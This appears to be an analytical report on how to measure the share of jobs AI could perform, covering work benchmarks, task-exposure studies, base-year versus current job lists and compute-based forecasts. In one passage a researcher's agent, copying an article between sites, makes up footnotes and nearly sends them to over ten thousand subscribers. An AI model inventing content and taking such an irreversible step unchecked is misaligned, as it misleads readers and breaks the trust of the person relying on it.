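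A commission also has to succeed as a whole. A client who orders a floor plan, several furniture layouts and a set of realistic images won't accept the plan if the images are unusable. If a project had five parts and AI had an independent 83% chance of getting each one right, it would get all five right only 39% of the time. With ten parts, it would get them all right 16% of the time. The parts of a real project aren't independent, but the example shows how AI could do well on most parts and still fail most projects.

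Length seems a less likely explanation. The freelance projects take longer than the GDPval tasks, but within the Remote Labor Index, AI does no worse on the longer projects than on the shorter ones.

Both tests supply a clear brief and the necessary files, so vague instructions are not the main cause of the gap either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests for Epoch AI and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions. The Remote Labor Index, for example, excludes projects that require talking to the client. Even an AI that scored 100% on both tests might not be able to keep the building-supplies firm's books from one month to the next.

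### A researcher's own tasks

A test can get closer to a real job by giving AI work that someone actually has to do. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher at Epoch AI chose three of his own tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each. He counted a task as done only if he would use the result.

| Task | What happened | Researcher's date for a 50% chance of success |
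|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | After two rounds of comments, he would still have rewritten it from scratch | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | The agent moved the main text to one site and made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

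The copying task, which normally takes him about two mostly tedious hours, best showed why reliability matters. At one point the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with its invented footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. He stepped in before it was sent, but the agent doesn't save him those two hours if he has to spend them watching the screen.

This is a small test by one person, who picked tasks he expected to be hard, and several newer versions of the models he used in early 2026 have since come out. But the test covers conditions that the large benchmarks mostly leave out, such as an organisation's own website, an editor's preferences and a button press that can't be undone. The researcher doubts that AI would replace him once it could do all three tasks, because he would probably move on to other work.

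In the same article, Epoch AI argues that GDPval is a poor early indicator of automation, because AI models matched experts on it soon after it appeared, yet the effects on the economy remained muted. Epoch AI attributes this weakness to the need for tests that people can run quickly and automatically, which favours tidy tasks with clear endings.

The criticism about tidy tasks is right, as the experiment with shortened requests suggests. The muted economic effects are weaker evidence, because firms can take years to use a system that already works. The complaint about automatic testing applies poorly to GDPval, since its main scores come from human experts who spend over an hour on each comparison.

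### Cognitive, physical and legal limits

Tests on real work are expensive, so they cover few occupations. To cover the whole US economy, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga scored O*NET's tasks from their descriptions, with a separate scale for each of three obstacles:

- Cognitive difficulty runs from tasks where the next step is obvious, through written procedures and judgement in context, to expert synthesis and original discovery.
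- Deployment difficulty runs from purely digital work to physical work so fast that a five-second pause would ruin it.
- Regulation runs from no restriction, through customers' preferences, professional standards and statutes, to acts such as sworn testimony that only a person can perform.

Separate scales help because one task can contain very different kinds of work. O*NET, for example, has a single entry for diagnosing and repairing heating systems. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split such entries into their component activities, so the diagnosis counts as difficult but digital and the repair as simple but physical. This gave them 23,850 items in 923 occupations, which they weighted by estimated working time.

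The paper treats judgement in context as the limit of AI's current cognitive ability. Judged only by how much thinking the work requires, AI could perform 93.7% of US labour time. Counting only purely digital work lowers the share to 44.7%, and also excluding work restricted by law or professional standards lowers it to 40.2%, the paper's headline figure.

The physical filter removes 49 percentage points and the legal filter only 4.5, but the legal filter would remove more under a stricter meaning of "perform". Like Eloundou and colleagues, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ask whether AI could halve the time a person spends on a task. They count a rule as a barrier only if it stops a licensed professional from using AI, so much of a doctor's or lawyer's work passes the legal filter. The 40.2% therefore measures exposure, and the share of work AI could legally take over completely must be smaller.

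The figure also depends heavily on which cognitive demands AI is assumed to meet. Counting only digital, unrestricted work that follows a set procedure gives 16.2%, and including work that needs judgement in context raises this by 24 points to 40.2%. The paper's text describes such judgement as already within reach, but its timetable lists only the 16.2% as accessible now and puts the 40.2% level about a year away.

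Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga had three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash) do this scoring. Each model rated every item, then read the others' reasoning and rated the disputed items again. The researchers used the majority's answer, and at least two models agreed on all three scales for 98.5% of items. But the models initially disagreed on 18% of all items about where to draw the line between procedure and judgement, the most common source of cognitive disputes.

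Agreement among models is also weak evidence that they are right, since they learned from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga acknowledge this, and they note that O*NET itself can be out of date, as it still lists darkroom film development among photographers' skills. A complete run costs under $100, and the method is useful for comparing kinds of work, but it can't replace watching AI attempt the work.

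### OpenAI's jobs framework

Some estimates go further and ask what would happen to the jobs. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, published by OpenAI in April, sorted more than 900 US occupations into four groups by their near-term prospects:

| Group | Share of jobs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | AI can do much of the work, people are not essential, and lower prices would not raise demand enough to protect jobs |
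| Reorganised | 24% | AI can do much of the work, but people remain essential and fewer may be needed |
| Growing | 12% | AI can do much of the work, and lower prices could create enough new demand to support more jobs |
| Little immediate change | 46% | No strong pressure in any one direction yet |

Richmond recognises three reasons why an occupation may need a person. The law may require a person to approve the work or answer for it, the work may be physical, or its value may depend on trust, care or teaching. AI could do most of a court reporter's tasks, for example, but most US jurisdictions still require a person to certify the transcript. The need for trust and care is harder to classify, because it may weaken if people get used to machines or if the human service becomes much more expensive.

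The 18% is not the share of jobs AI could perform, because whether a job belongs in that group depends partly on customers, who may want much more of something once it gets cheaper. Even if AI could do most of the work in two occupations, one could grow while the other shrinks. By Richmond's measure, about 72% of working time in the growing group is exposed to AI, compared with 67% in the group facing reorganisation.

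OpenAI sells the technology whose effects this framework describes, so it benefits if readers believe that its products are capable and will do limited damage to employment. The framework also uses OpenAI's own models to estimate how essential people are and how much demand would rise if prices fell by 10%. The exposure ratings come from the 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, so they predate most of the progress described above.

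Richmond calls the categories a map of where pressure may emerge, not forecasts of job losses. Unemployment figures do not yet support the categories. Between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in the higher-risk group and 0.6 points in the group with little immediate change. This doesn't refute the framework, because many other things affect unemployment, but for now the 18% rests mainly on a language model's judgement.

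### A measure for each condition

The measures below come from different models and different kinds of work, so one can't multiply them together to get a share of jobs.

| Condition | Measure | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, compared with an expert | GPT-5.4's score on GDPval | 83% | March 2026 |
| Quality, acceptable to a client | Best score on the Remote Labor Index | 21.25% | About October 2026 |
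| Reliability | Share of GPT-5's GDPval failures rated catastrophic | About 3% | October 2025 |
| Oversight | Average time for an expert to review one GDPval product | 109 minutes | October 2025 |
| Set-up and context | Usable results in Epoch AI's test on a researcher's tasks | 0 of 3 | February 2026 |
| Cost | Expert's cost divided by cost with GPT-5, review and rework | 1.18 | October 2025 |
| Physical means | US labour time that is purely digital, from Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | 48.9% | March 2026 |
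| Legal permission | US labour time free of professional or legal barriers to using AI, from the same paper | 80.4% | March 2026 |

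## Which year's jobs are counted

All of these measures compare recent AI with recent work, so the date of the job list hardly affects them. The date matters more in a forecast for 2040, where "AI can do half of all jobs" could mean half of the jobs people hold when the forecaster writes or half of the jobs they hold in 2040. An AI system could meet one of these standards and fall far short of the other.

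The base-year share is the share of work that AI could do on a list from one named year. The current share uses the list of jobs people hold at the time of measurement. For each task, let v be its weight in the base year (in hours, say) and u its weight in the year of measurement. Let a be 1 if AI can do the task in the year of measurement and 0 if it can't:

base-year share = Σ (v × a) ÷ Σ v

current share = Σ (u × a) ÷ Σ u

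Both formulas use the same AI system and differ only in their weights. Tasks that nobody did in the base year have v = 0, so they don't count toward the base-year share even if they have since become important. The current share likewise excludes tasks that people have stopped doing, since these have u = 0, no matter how well AI does them.

### The same choice in price indices

Statisticians who measure inflation face this problem too, because they track the cost of a basket of goods and have to decide which year's basket to use. Suppose a household in the base year buys 10 haircuts and 10 long-distance phone calls, all at $5 each. Years later a haircut costs $20 and a call costs $1, and the household buys 10 haircuts and 50 calls.

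| Basket | Cost at old prices | Cost at new prices | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base year: 10 haircuts, 10 calls | $100 | $210 | Up 110% |
| Current: 10 haircuts, 50 calls | $300 | $250 | Down 17% |

Prices more than doubled or fell by a sixth, depending on the basket, and both calculations are correct. Economists call an index that uses the base-year basket a Laspeyres index and one that uses the current basket a Paasche index. A base-year basket gives a steady comparison, but over the decades it includes more and more goods that people no longer buy. A current basket reflects what people buy now, but it requires old prices for goods that may not have existed then, such as smartphones in 1950.

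Statistical agencies usually compromise by updating the basket every year or so and linking the short comparisons into a chain. This works because each link is a rate of change, and rates of change can be multiplied together. A job-share threshold is a level, so it can't be chained this way, and 10% of the jobs of 2025 is a different test from 10% of the jobs of 2030.

The comparison also breaks down because shoppers tend to buy more of whatever gets cheaper, as the household did with phone calls, while people stop doing work once machines do it better. A list of current jobs therefore loses the tasks that machines do better. A price index would behave the same way if statisticians removed each product from the basket as soon as its price fell.

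### Farm work since 1800

Farming shows how far apart the two shares can get. Roughly three quarters of American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines have taken over most of the ploughing, sowing, reaping and threshing that used to fill a farmer's year. Suppose they can do 90% of the farm work of 1800 and, to keep the sum simple, no other work at all:

base-year share = 75% × 90% = 67.5%

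Farm jobs make up less than 2% of current jobs, so on a current list the same machines would score below 2% even if they could do every farm job without help. They can't do them all, because much of today's farm work is driving the machines, repairing them and running the business that owns them.

If someone in 1800 had set a threshold at "machines can do half of all jobs", farm equipment would, on these figures, have crossed it without computers. That would have been an enormous event, since most families had to find another way to earn a living, but it would not have been a sign that machines were about to do the other half. A combine harvester can replace dozens of people with sickles, but it can't write a letter. Brynjolfsson makes the same point with imaginary machines in his story about Daedalus.

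The 67.5% figure also depends on whether "could perform" allows for human help. If it doesn't, most farm machinery of the last century could perform no jobs, because machines like combines usually have a driver.

### New work

Farm workers' descendants mostly took other jobs, many of them new. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured how much of US employment is in such new jobs. Americans describe their occupations to the census in their own words, and Census Bureau coders match each description to an index of roughly 35,000 job titles. When coders keep seeing a title that fits nothing in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The 2010 edition added wind turbine technicians and sommeliers, and the 2018 edition added cybersecurity analysts and drama therapists.

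Autor and colleagues compared successive editions and excluded additions that only reworded an older title. They estimated that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

The 60% is approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that workers are spread evenly across the titles in an occupation, so if 40 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, they counted 40% of its workers as doing new work. They could check this assumption against records from 1940, which preserve what people wrote about their jobs. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more people in those titles, but the increase was less than proportional, so the method may overstate new work where new titles are common. It probably also understates new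 work to some extent, because the bureau rarely deletes titles that have died out, which inflates the number of old titles.

Autor and colleagues note that new job titles more often describe a new specialty within existing work, or a niche service that has become common, than something humans had never done. Their examples include fingernail technicians, added in 2000, and solar photovoltaic electricians, added in 2018. An electrician from 1940 would recognise much of what a solar electrician does. The Wright brothers are an exception. They told the 1900 census that they were bicycle merchants and the 1910 census that they were inventors of aeroplanes.

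The census added titles such as pediatric orthodontist after 1940, but the profession of dentistry already existed. So the 60% does not mean that a machine able to do every job of 1940 would fail at 60% of today's. Looser versions of the finding can easily give that impression. For example, Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that 60% of jobs in 2018 "were in professions that did not exist in 1940".

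The estimate gives a rough idea of how fast a job list goes out of date. If new titles had arrived at a steady rate, about 1.2% of the employment still in old titles would have moved to new ones each year. A list would then miss about 11% of employment after ten years and 21% after twenty. At that pace, a threshold based on the jobs of 2025 would miss little new work in 2030 but a lot by 2060. AI could speed up or slow down the pace.

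New work also appears in different places from the work it replaces. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Autor and colleagues matched patents to occupations and found that new job titles tended to emerge where inventions improved or extended what an occupation produces. Inventions that took over workers' tasks did not predict where new titles would appear. The base year therefore affects which kinds of work are counted, as well as how old that work is. Typing and filing would probably add more to an AI system's score on a 1980 list than on a list from this year.

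### Cheaper work takes a smaller share of spending

Even if nobody ever invented a new job, the weights on old ones would change as AI made some work cheaper. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, include this effect in a model of the US economy. In their model, the share of current spending that goes to a task is:

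share = ω × (c ÷ P)^(1 − σ)

Here ω is the task's share of spending in the base year, c is its cost relative to its base-year cost, and P is an average price for all tasks. The elasticity, σ, describes how strongly buyers respond to relative prices. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, so when one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers purchase about 0.5% more of it relative to the other.

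Suppose AI can do tasks worth half of base-year spending, and that using it cuts their cost by 90%. The other tasks cost the same as before. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is a square root, and P cancels out because it affects all tasks equally:

AI tasks: 0.5 × √0.1 = 0.158

other tasks: 0.5 × √1 = 0.5

AI tasks' share of current spending = 0.158 ÷ (0.158 + 0.5) = 24%

People buy about 3.2 times as much of the cheap work relative to the rest, but each unit costs a tenth as much, so its share of total spending falls. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts toward work whose productivity has not improved.

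The AI system can do 50% of base-year work, but the tasks it can do account for only 24% of current spending. Its score is zero if we count only work that people still do, because they have handed over everything it can do. The system would therefore meet a threshold of "30% of the economy's work" using base-year weights but miss it using current ones.

The 24% figure depends heavily on the elasticity. Korinek and colleagues trace their value for it to an estimate based on three broad groups of occupations, and they say published estimates range from below one to above one.

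| Elasticity | Share of current spending on the AI tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 (buyers don't respond to price) | 9% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 91% |

At an elasticity of 1, the extra purchases offset the lower price and the share stays at 50%. At an elasticity above 1, work that AI makes cheaper accounts for a growing share of spending, as sometimes happens when a lower price greatly expands the market. The two lists then diverge in the opposite direction, and a threshold based on current spending becomes easier to meet.

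A 90% cut is also larger than anything Korinek and colleagues expect soon. In their most extreme scenario for 2030, AI lowers the cost of the work it does by about 55%, which would leave the tasks in this example with 40% of spending. Prices also fall only where people use AI, so slow adoption keeps the two lists similar. If firms used AI for 40% of the work it could do, and saved the full 90% on that work, those tasks would still take up about 42% of spending.

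Korinek and colleagues allow for new work too. In their mildest scenario, new human work amounts to half of the work AI automates, a ratio they take from earlier economic research. The ratio is a quarter in the middle scenario and zero in the extreme one. These are assumptions, and nobody knows yet which is closest.

### How three sets of researchers date their thresholds

Researchers who have thought about this problem usually attach a date to their definitions, but they attach it to different things.

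Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, weights cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2020. His starting point for a period of rapid change is AI that could readily automate 20% of these tasks by value, and he estimates how much more computing power it would take to reach 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. The definition also requires enough computer chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the tasks.

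Weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020 keeps the milestone about the same size in any later year. World output was around $100 trillion and about half of it went to workers, so Davidson values 20% of their work at roughly $10 trillion a year. He expects the tasks' share of output to fall after they are automated, but this doesn't affect whether AI has reached the milestone. A task invented in 2027 doesn't count toward the percentage because it had no economic value in 2020. Davidson acknowledges that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that the percentage will be hard to measure.

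Korinek and colleagues write that AI performs "almost half of today's cognitive work" by 2030 in their extreme scenario. "Today" suggests September 2026, when they published the paper, but the model's base period is 2024, which they chose as the last year before the use of large language models spread. The "almost half" follows from three numbers. AI affects 50% of the economy's tasks, people use it for 60% of the occasions on which they do those tasks, and cognitive occupations account for 62.4% of employment in 2025:

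0.50 × 0.60 ÷ 0.624 = 48%

This figure counts work that AI actually does. Without the 60% factor, AI would affect about 80% of base-year cognitive work in the same scenario, so quoting "almost half" as the share AI could do would greatly understate its capability.

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, asking when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019". Specifying the year keeps the standard fixed, because workers with better tools might be harder to beat in 2050. The definition in the body of the paper omits "in 2019", which appears only in the survey text at the back.

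The task list is less firmly dated. The survey defined the relevant tasks as those in O*NET, which it described as covering "current occupations", but it did not specify a release of the database, which changes over time. Most respondents who had a database in mind were probably thinking of O*NET as it was in 2019. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching the threshold by 2060. At the average pace of new work since 1940, more than a third of employment in 2060 would be in job titles that did not exist in 2019, so the choice of release would make a real difference when judging whether the threshold had been reached.

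Zhang and colleagues also repeated a 2016 survey question, in its original wording, with people who had answered it then. The question, which Grace and colleagues asked again in 2023, is about doing every task "better and more cheaply" and doesn't specify which year's tasks or workers it means. Among the 49 people whose answers they could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small to rule out chance.

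The change of wording complicates Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the two surveys. They treat the 2060 date from new respondents as a sign of stable opinion because the 2016 survey had produced 2058. But the 2019 wording requires 90% of tasks instead of all of them and has no cost condition, so it should be easier to satisfy. If researchers' views had stayed the same, one might expect an earlier date.

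| Source | What has a date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Economic value of tasks, in 2020 | How to measure the percentage |
| Korinek and colleagues | Spending on tasks, in 2024 | "Today" in the summary doesn't name the year |
| Zhang and colleagues, new respondents | The human worker, in 2019 | Which release of O*NET |
| Zhang and colleagues, returning respondents | Nothing | Which tasks and which workers |

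### Grading a forecast from 2018

A date should make it possible to check a forecast later, and one forecast is old enough to try. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and got 164 complete responses. They asked what percentage of human tasks AI could feasibly do, defining human tasks as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do". The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year forecast fell due in the summer of 2023, and the ten-year one falls due in 2028.

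The five-year forecast can look roughly right or badly wrong, depending on which 2023 estimate it is compared with. Eloundou and colleagues found that between 3% and 49% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed, depending on how they treated additional software, though this is a share of workers and the survey was about tasks. In June 2023, Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

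Davidson based this on the size of the AI market. If workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, automating 1% of their tasks should be worth about $500 billion a year. Estimates of the market's size at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion. But sales are a doubtful measure of capability, because his definition includes tasks that firms could profitably automate within a year, even if they had not yet started.

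For 2026, a straight line between the survey's medians for 2023 and 2028 gives about 52%. Recent estimates fall on both sides of it:

| What is counted | Share | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| US labour time, judged only by the thinking required | 93.7% | Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, March 2026 |
| The same, limited to digital work without legal or professional barriers | 40.2% | Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, March 2026 |
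| The same, limited to work that follows a set procedure | 16.2% | Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, March 2026 |
| Tasks that AI affects, judged by how people use Claude at work | 14% | Korinek and colleagues, mid-2026 |
| Work actually done with AI (14% of tasks × 10% of occasions) | 1.4% | Korinek and colleagues, mid-2026 |

None of these answers the question Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked, which was whether AI could complete a task at least as well as a typical person. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ask instead whether AI could halve the time a person needs. The 14% comes from records of what people use one company's AI for, so it misses anything AI could do that nobody has tried. Scores on tests such as GDPval don't help much either, because the Gruetzemacher survey covered everything people are paid to do.

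The units also differ. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted unique tasks, regardless of how long each takes. If their 60% for 2028 were a share of working time, machines would have to do a good deal of physical work to reach it, because Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga count only 48.9% of US labour time as purely digital. The same AI could score higher or lower when measured by number of tasks.

The biggest problem is the starting figure of 21.5%, which is itself an opinion because nobody measured what AI could do in 2018 on the survey's scale. People would give a higher figure for 2018 if they counted any system that engineers could build with enough effort than if they counted only products on sale, and that difference carries through to 2023 and 2028. Judging the forecast fairly would require taking the tasks in a 2018 release of O*NET, choosing one standard for "could", and applying it to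 the AI of each year. Until someone does this, whether the forecast looks cautious or much too bold depends on whether a reader counts any task AI can speed up or only whole tasks AI can do alone.

Narrower milestones are easier to grade, but AI may be able to meet one before anyone tests it. Zhang and colleagues also asked when AI would beat the best human players at new levels of *Angry Birds*, a video game with a regular contest between people and machines. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by late 2022. When they published their results in June 2022, no machine had done it, but no large laboratory had seriously tried, so it might already have been feasible. Similarly, they noted that language models could probably already write a good history essay, but as far as they knew, nobody had run the test.

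### The case for each list

A base-year list is useful for comparing AI at different times or comparing forecasts. The base-year share cannot fall as long as the conditions for "could" stay the same and AI doesn't lose abilities. Two forecasters who disagree about 2035 can find out who was right if they both use the jobs of 2024, however the labour market changes in between.

A threshold based on a past year's jobs becomes less relevant over time, as farming shows. Knowing that AI can do most of the jobs of a generation ago does little to help a government estimate how many people might need a new job next year. The threshold also becomes harder to test. To find out whether AI can do a job that disappeared twenty years ago, an evaluator needs the old software, realistic versions of the requests customers used to make, and someone who remembers what good work looked like.

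For a government making decisions about unemployment insurance or training, a list of current jobs is clearly the better list. It includes new occupations, leaves out those that no longer exist, and weights the rest by how people spend their time now. Evaluators can also find workers in these jobs to provide the tasks and judge the results.

The share of current jobs AI could do doesn't correspond to a fixed level of AI capability. Suppose AI can do 20 of every 100 hours of work, and people hand over all 20 and spend the time on work AI can't do. The base-year share is still 20%, but the current share has dropped to zero, even though the AI hasn't changed. A law that applied whenever AI could do 10% of current jobs would have come into force and then lapsed because people changed how they spent their working day.

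## How much more capability a larger share requires

If the job list stays fixed, AI can reach a higher share only by becoming more capable. How much more capable depends on how hard the remaining jobs are. AI that can do 10% of the jobs on a list might need only a slight improvement to do 50%, or decades of further research.

On a graph with the share of work along the bottom and the capability AI needs to do that share up the side, a steeper line means AI must improve more to do the same amount of additional work. Two thresholds such as 10% and 50% may therefore be only months apart if the line between them is nearly level, or decades apart if it is steep.

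The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured the same idea as a landscape that gradually floods. The height of the land is how difficult a task is for machines, and the water level is what AI can do. Davidson's 2023 report uses this picture and makes each task's area proportional to its economic value in 2020. The same rise in water covers more land where the ground is flatter, so a given gain in capability brings a larger share of tasks by value within AI's reach when many of them are similarly difficult.

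### Davidson's effective-compute gap

Davidson's model was an early attempt to quantify the whole graph. It covers only cognitive tasks, in which he includes any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with their brain. A plumber's decision about how to fix a leak therefore counts, but using a wrench doesn't, so a system at 100% on this graph still couldn't do the plumber's job.

He measures capability by the effective compute that goes into training an AI system:

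effective compute = money spent × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations the training would have needed with 2020 algorithms. If researchers find a method that needs half as many operations, effective compute doubles on the same hardware.

Davidson's central guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 of these operations. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the report, he estimates that this is 10,000 times what AI able to do 20% of those tasks would take. He interpolates between these two figures to estimate the requirements for shares in between. The table illustrates this by spreading the gap evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the curve in his model may differ.

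| Share of cognitive tasks | Effective compute, compared with the 20% level |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 |
| 40% | 10 times |
| 50% | 32 times |
| 60% | 100 times |
| 80% | 1,000 times |
| 100% | 10,000 times |

Each additional 20 percentage points in the share of jobs AI could perform requires ten times as much effective compute, so going from 50% to 100% requires about 316 times as much. If the same pattern held below 20%, AI that could perform 10% of jobs would need about a third as much effective compute as AI that could perform 20%.

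The first 20% may be the hardest. The largest training run Davidson knew of in 2022 used about 3 × 10^24 operations. His guesses imply that AI would need roughly 30 million times that much effective compute to reach 20%, and then only a further 10,000-fold increase to do everything else.

### Where the 10,000 comes from

Davidson estimated the gap by weighing several rough comparisons. One extended the trends in OpenAI's GPT models' scores on language tests, which suggested that models would need 10,000 to 100,000 times more compute to master the hardest tests than the easiest. He lowered this estimate because newer training methods use compute more efficiently, then raised it because real work varies more than tests do. He settled on about 100,000 times.

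Comparing human and chimpanzee brains suggests a smaller gap. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees'. If chimpanzees could do less than 20% of cognitive work even if they had evolved to do it, a gap of 10 to 100 times might be enough to go from 20% to 100%. But this treats intelligence as a single scale, and Davidson notes that machines are far better at some tasks than others. A calculator multiplies seven-digit numbers easily but can do almost nothing else. AI could likewise reach 20% through its particular strengths and still be far from 100%.

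Davidson's best guess was a gap of 10,000 times, but he wrote that neither 10 times nor 100 million times would surprise him. The next table shows how long each of these gaps would take to close at three rates of growth in effective compute. The slowest is the starting rate in an earlier forecast that Davidson built on. He thought growth would probably exceed 5 times a year once AI could do 20% of tasks, and could reach 100 times a year.

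| Gap between 20% and 100% | Growth of 2.3 times a year | 5 times a year | 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 years | 1.4 years | 6 months |
| 10,000 times | 11 years | 5.7 years | 2 years |
| 100 million times | 22 years | 11 years | 4 years |

Davidson expects growth to speed up because investors will spend more and AI will do part of the research. He guesses that AI at the 20% level would make AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times faster, and that the speedup would grow as AI improves. In his simulations, this speedup cuts the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a summary published with the model, gives a median of 3.6 years between the two thresholds and a median date of 2045 for 100%.

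### How the model has held up

The most basic objection is that the model measures everything in compute. Some tasks may depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, or on a research idea that nobody has had. For those tasks, expressing the gap as a multiple of compute gives a false impression of how close AI is to performing them.

The dates now look late. Subtracting one median from the other is inexact but close enough here, and it puts AI at 20% of cognitive tasks in about 2041. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 already matched or beat experts on 83% of GDPval's self-contained office tasks. Davidson's standard, that firms could readily automate the task, is much stricter, but fifteen years is a long time to allow for meeting it.

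If Davidson's dates for both thresholds are too late because he overestimated the compute needed for full automation, he probably overestimated the gap between them too. He wrote that if 10^30 operations were enough for 100%, his best guess for the gap would fall to a factor of between 100 and 1,000. Nobody has been able to test the size of the gap directly, because there is no agreement that AI has reached even 20% by his definition.

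### Workers' grades on written tasks

Researchers can test existing systems on a large, fixed set of tasks instead of estimating what future systems will need. At MIT, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this with tasks from O*NET in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. GPT-4 identified 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks as ones where a language model could reduce a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then turned these into short assignments that included all the necessary information. In one example, a restaurant's payment system has failed and a server has to write out three bills by hand, with happy-hour discounts and separate taxes on food and alcohol.

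The researchers gave the assignments to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and asked for answers of at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation checked that each assignment was realistic, then graded five answers to it on a nine-point scale without being told that AI had written them. The results so far cover 12,078 assignments and 60,845 grades.

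| Standard | Share of answers that met it |
|---|---|
| Usable without edits | 60.0% |
| Usable, and at least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| Usable, and better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

Success rates fell surprisingly little as tasks got longer. For the leading models of spring 2024, the estimated chance of a usable answer was 67% on tasks that take a person about 6 minutes, 57% on a typical task of nearly three hours, and 44% on tasks of about five days. Newer models improved by similar amounts at every task length. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

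Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide. The alternative, a crashing wave, would be a sudden jump from near-certain failure to near-certain success on tasks of a particular length. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, or 78% to 91% if success means doing better work than an average person. They describe these projections as an upper bound, because money for ever larger training runs may become scarce and progress in algorithms may be slowing.

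AI can cross job-share thresholds quickly even if its success rates improve gradually. Suppose AI "could" do a task once it succeeds 80% of the time. On the study's trend, the length of task that AI completes at any given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. The longest tasks take five days, about 1,200 times as long as the six-minute shortest ones, which is a little over ten doublings. If only length mattered, the longest tasks would therefore reach 80% just over two years after the shortest, and nearly the whole set would go from failing to passing in that time. The change would take longer because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and average success rates can mask some tasks that AI almost always gets wrong.

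These success rates do not measure the share of jobs AI could perform. The first version of the paper, released in spring 2026, warned against treating them even as the share of tasks that firms could automate, partly because the assignments supplied information that workers normally have to find. The sample also leaves out purely physical work, so the success rate for repair workers' tasks, the highest at 69.0%, does not cover actual repairs. Lawyers' tasks had the lowest rate, 49.8%.

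The 700-word limit raises doubts about the results for the longest tasks. One task, which takes a person about a week, was to design a nine-month training programme for future supervisors at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. A 700-word answer can describe such a programme convincingly without showing whether managers would release people from their shifts to attend it. Mertens and colleagues reply that the limit should hurt AI most on long tasks, which would make success fall faster as tasks get longer. That is true if graders penalise missing detail, but they can't easily penalise problems that the answer doesn't reveal.

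The study is also unfinished. The title of the July 2026 version no longer includes "Preliminary", but the data still come from a first wave that covers 57.6% of the intended tasks. The newest model tested is more than a year old.

### Why a time horizon is not a share of jobs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a system's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Using 170 software and research tasks lasting from seconds to several hours, METR found that the horizon doubled every four to seven months. Mertens and colleagues compare their own research with this work.

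Time horizons help with forecasts because they measure how fast AI is improving on one consistent scale, which a test score can't do once it nears 100%. But converting a horizon into a share of jobs would require knowing that length makes tasks harder for AI in the same way across the economy. The MIT results suggest that it doesn't, since Mertens and colleagues found no statistically clear link between length and success in half of the 22 groups of occupations.

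Where they did find one, it was much weaker than in METR's data. Starting from a 60% success rate, their estimate and METR's imply very different results for longer tasks:

| Length of task | Success, MIT estimate | Success, METR estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting length | 60% | 60% |
| 10 times as long | 53% | 34% |
| 100 times as long | 47% | 15% |

Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed its result. Errors in workers' estimates of task length would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference, typically more than fivefold. The most likely remaining cause is that the kind of work differs. A memo with one weak paragraph is often still usable, but one wrong line can stop a program from running.

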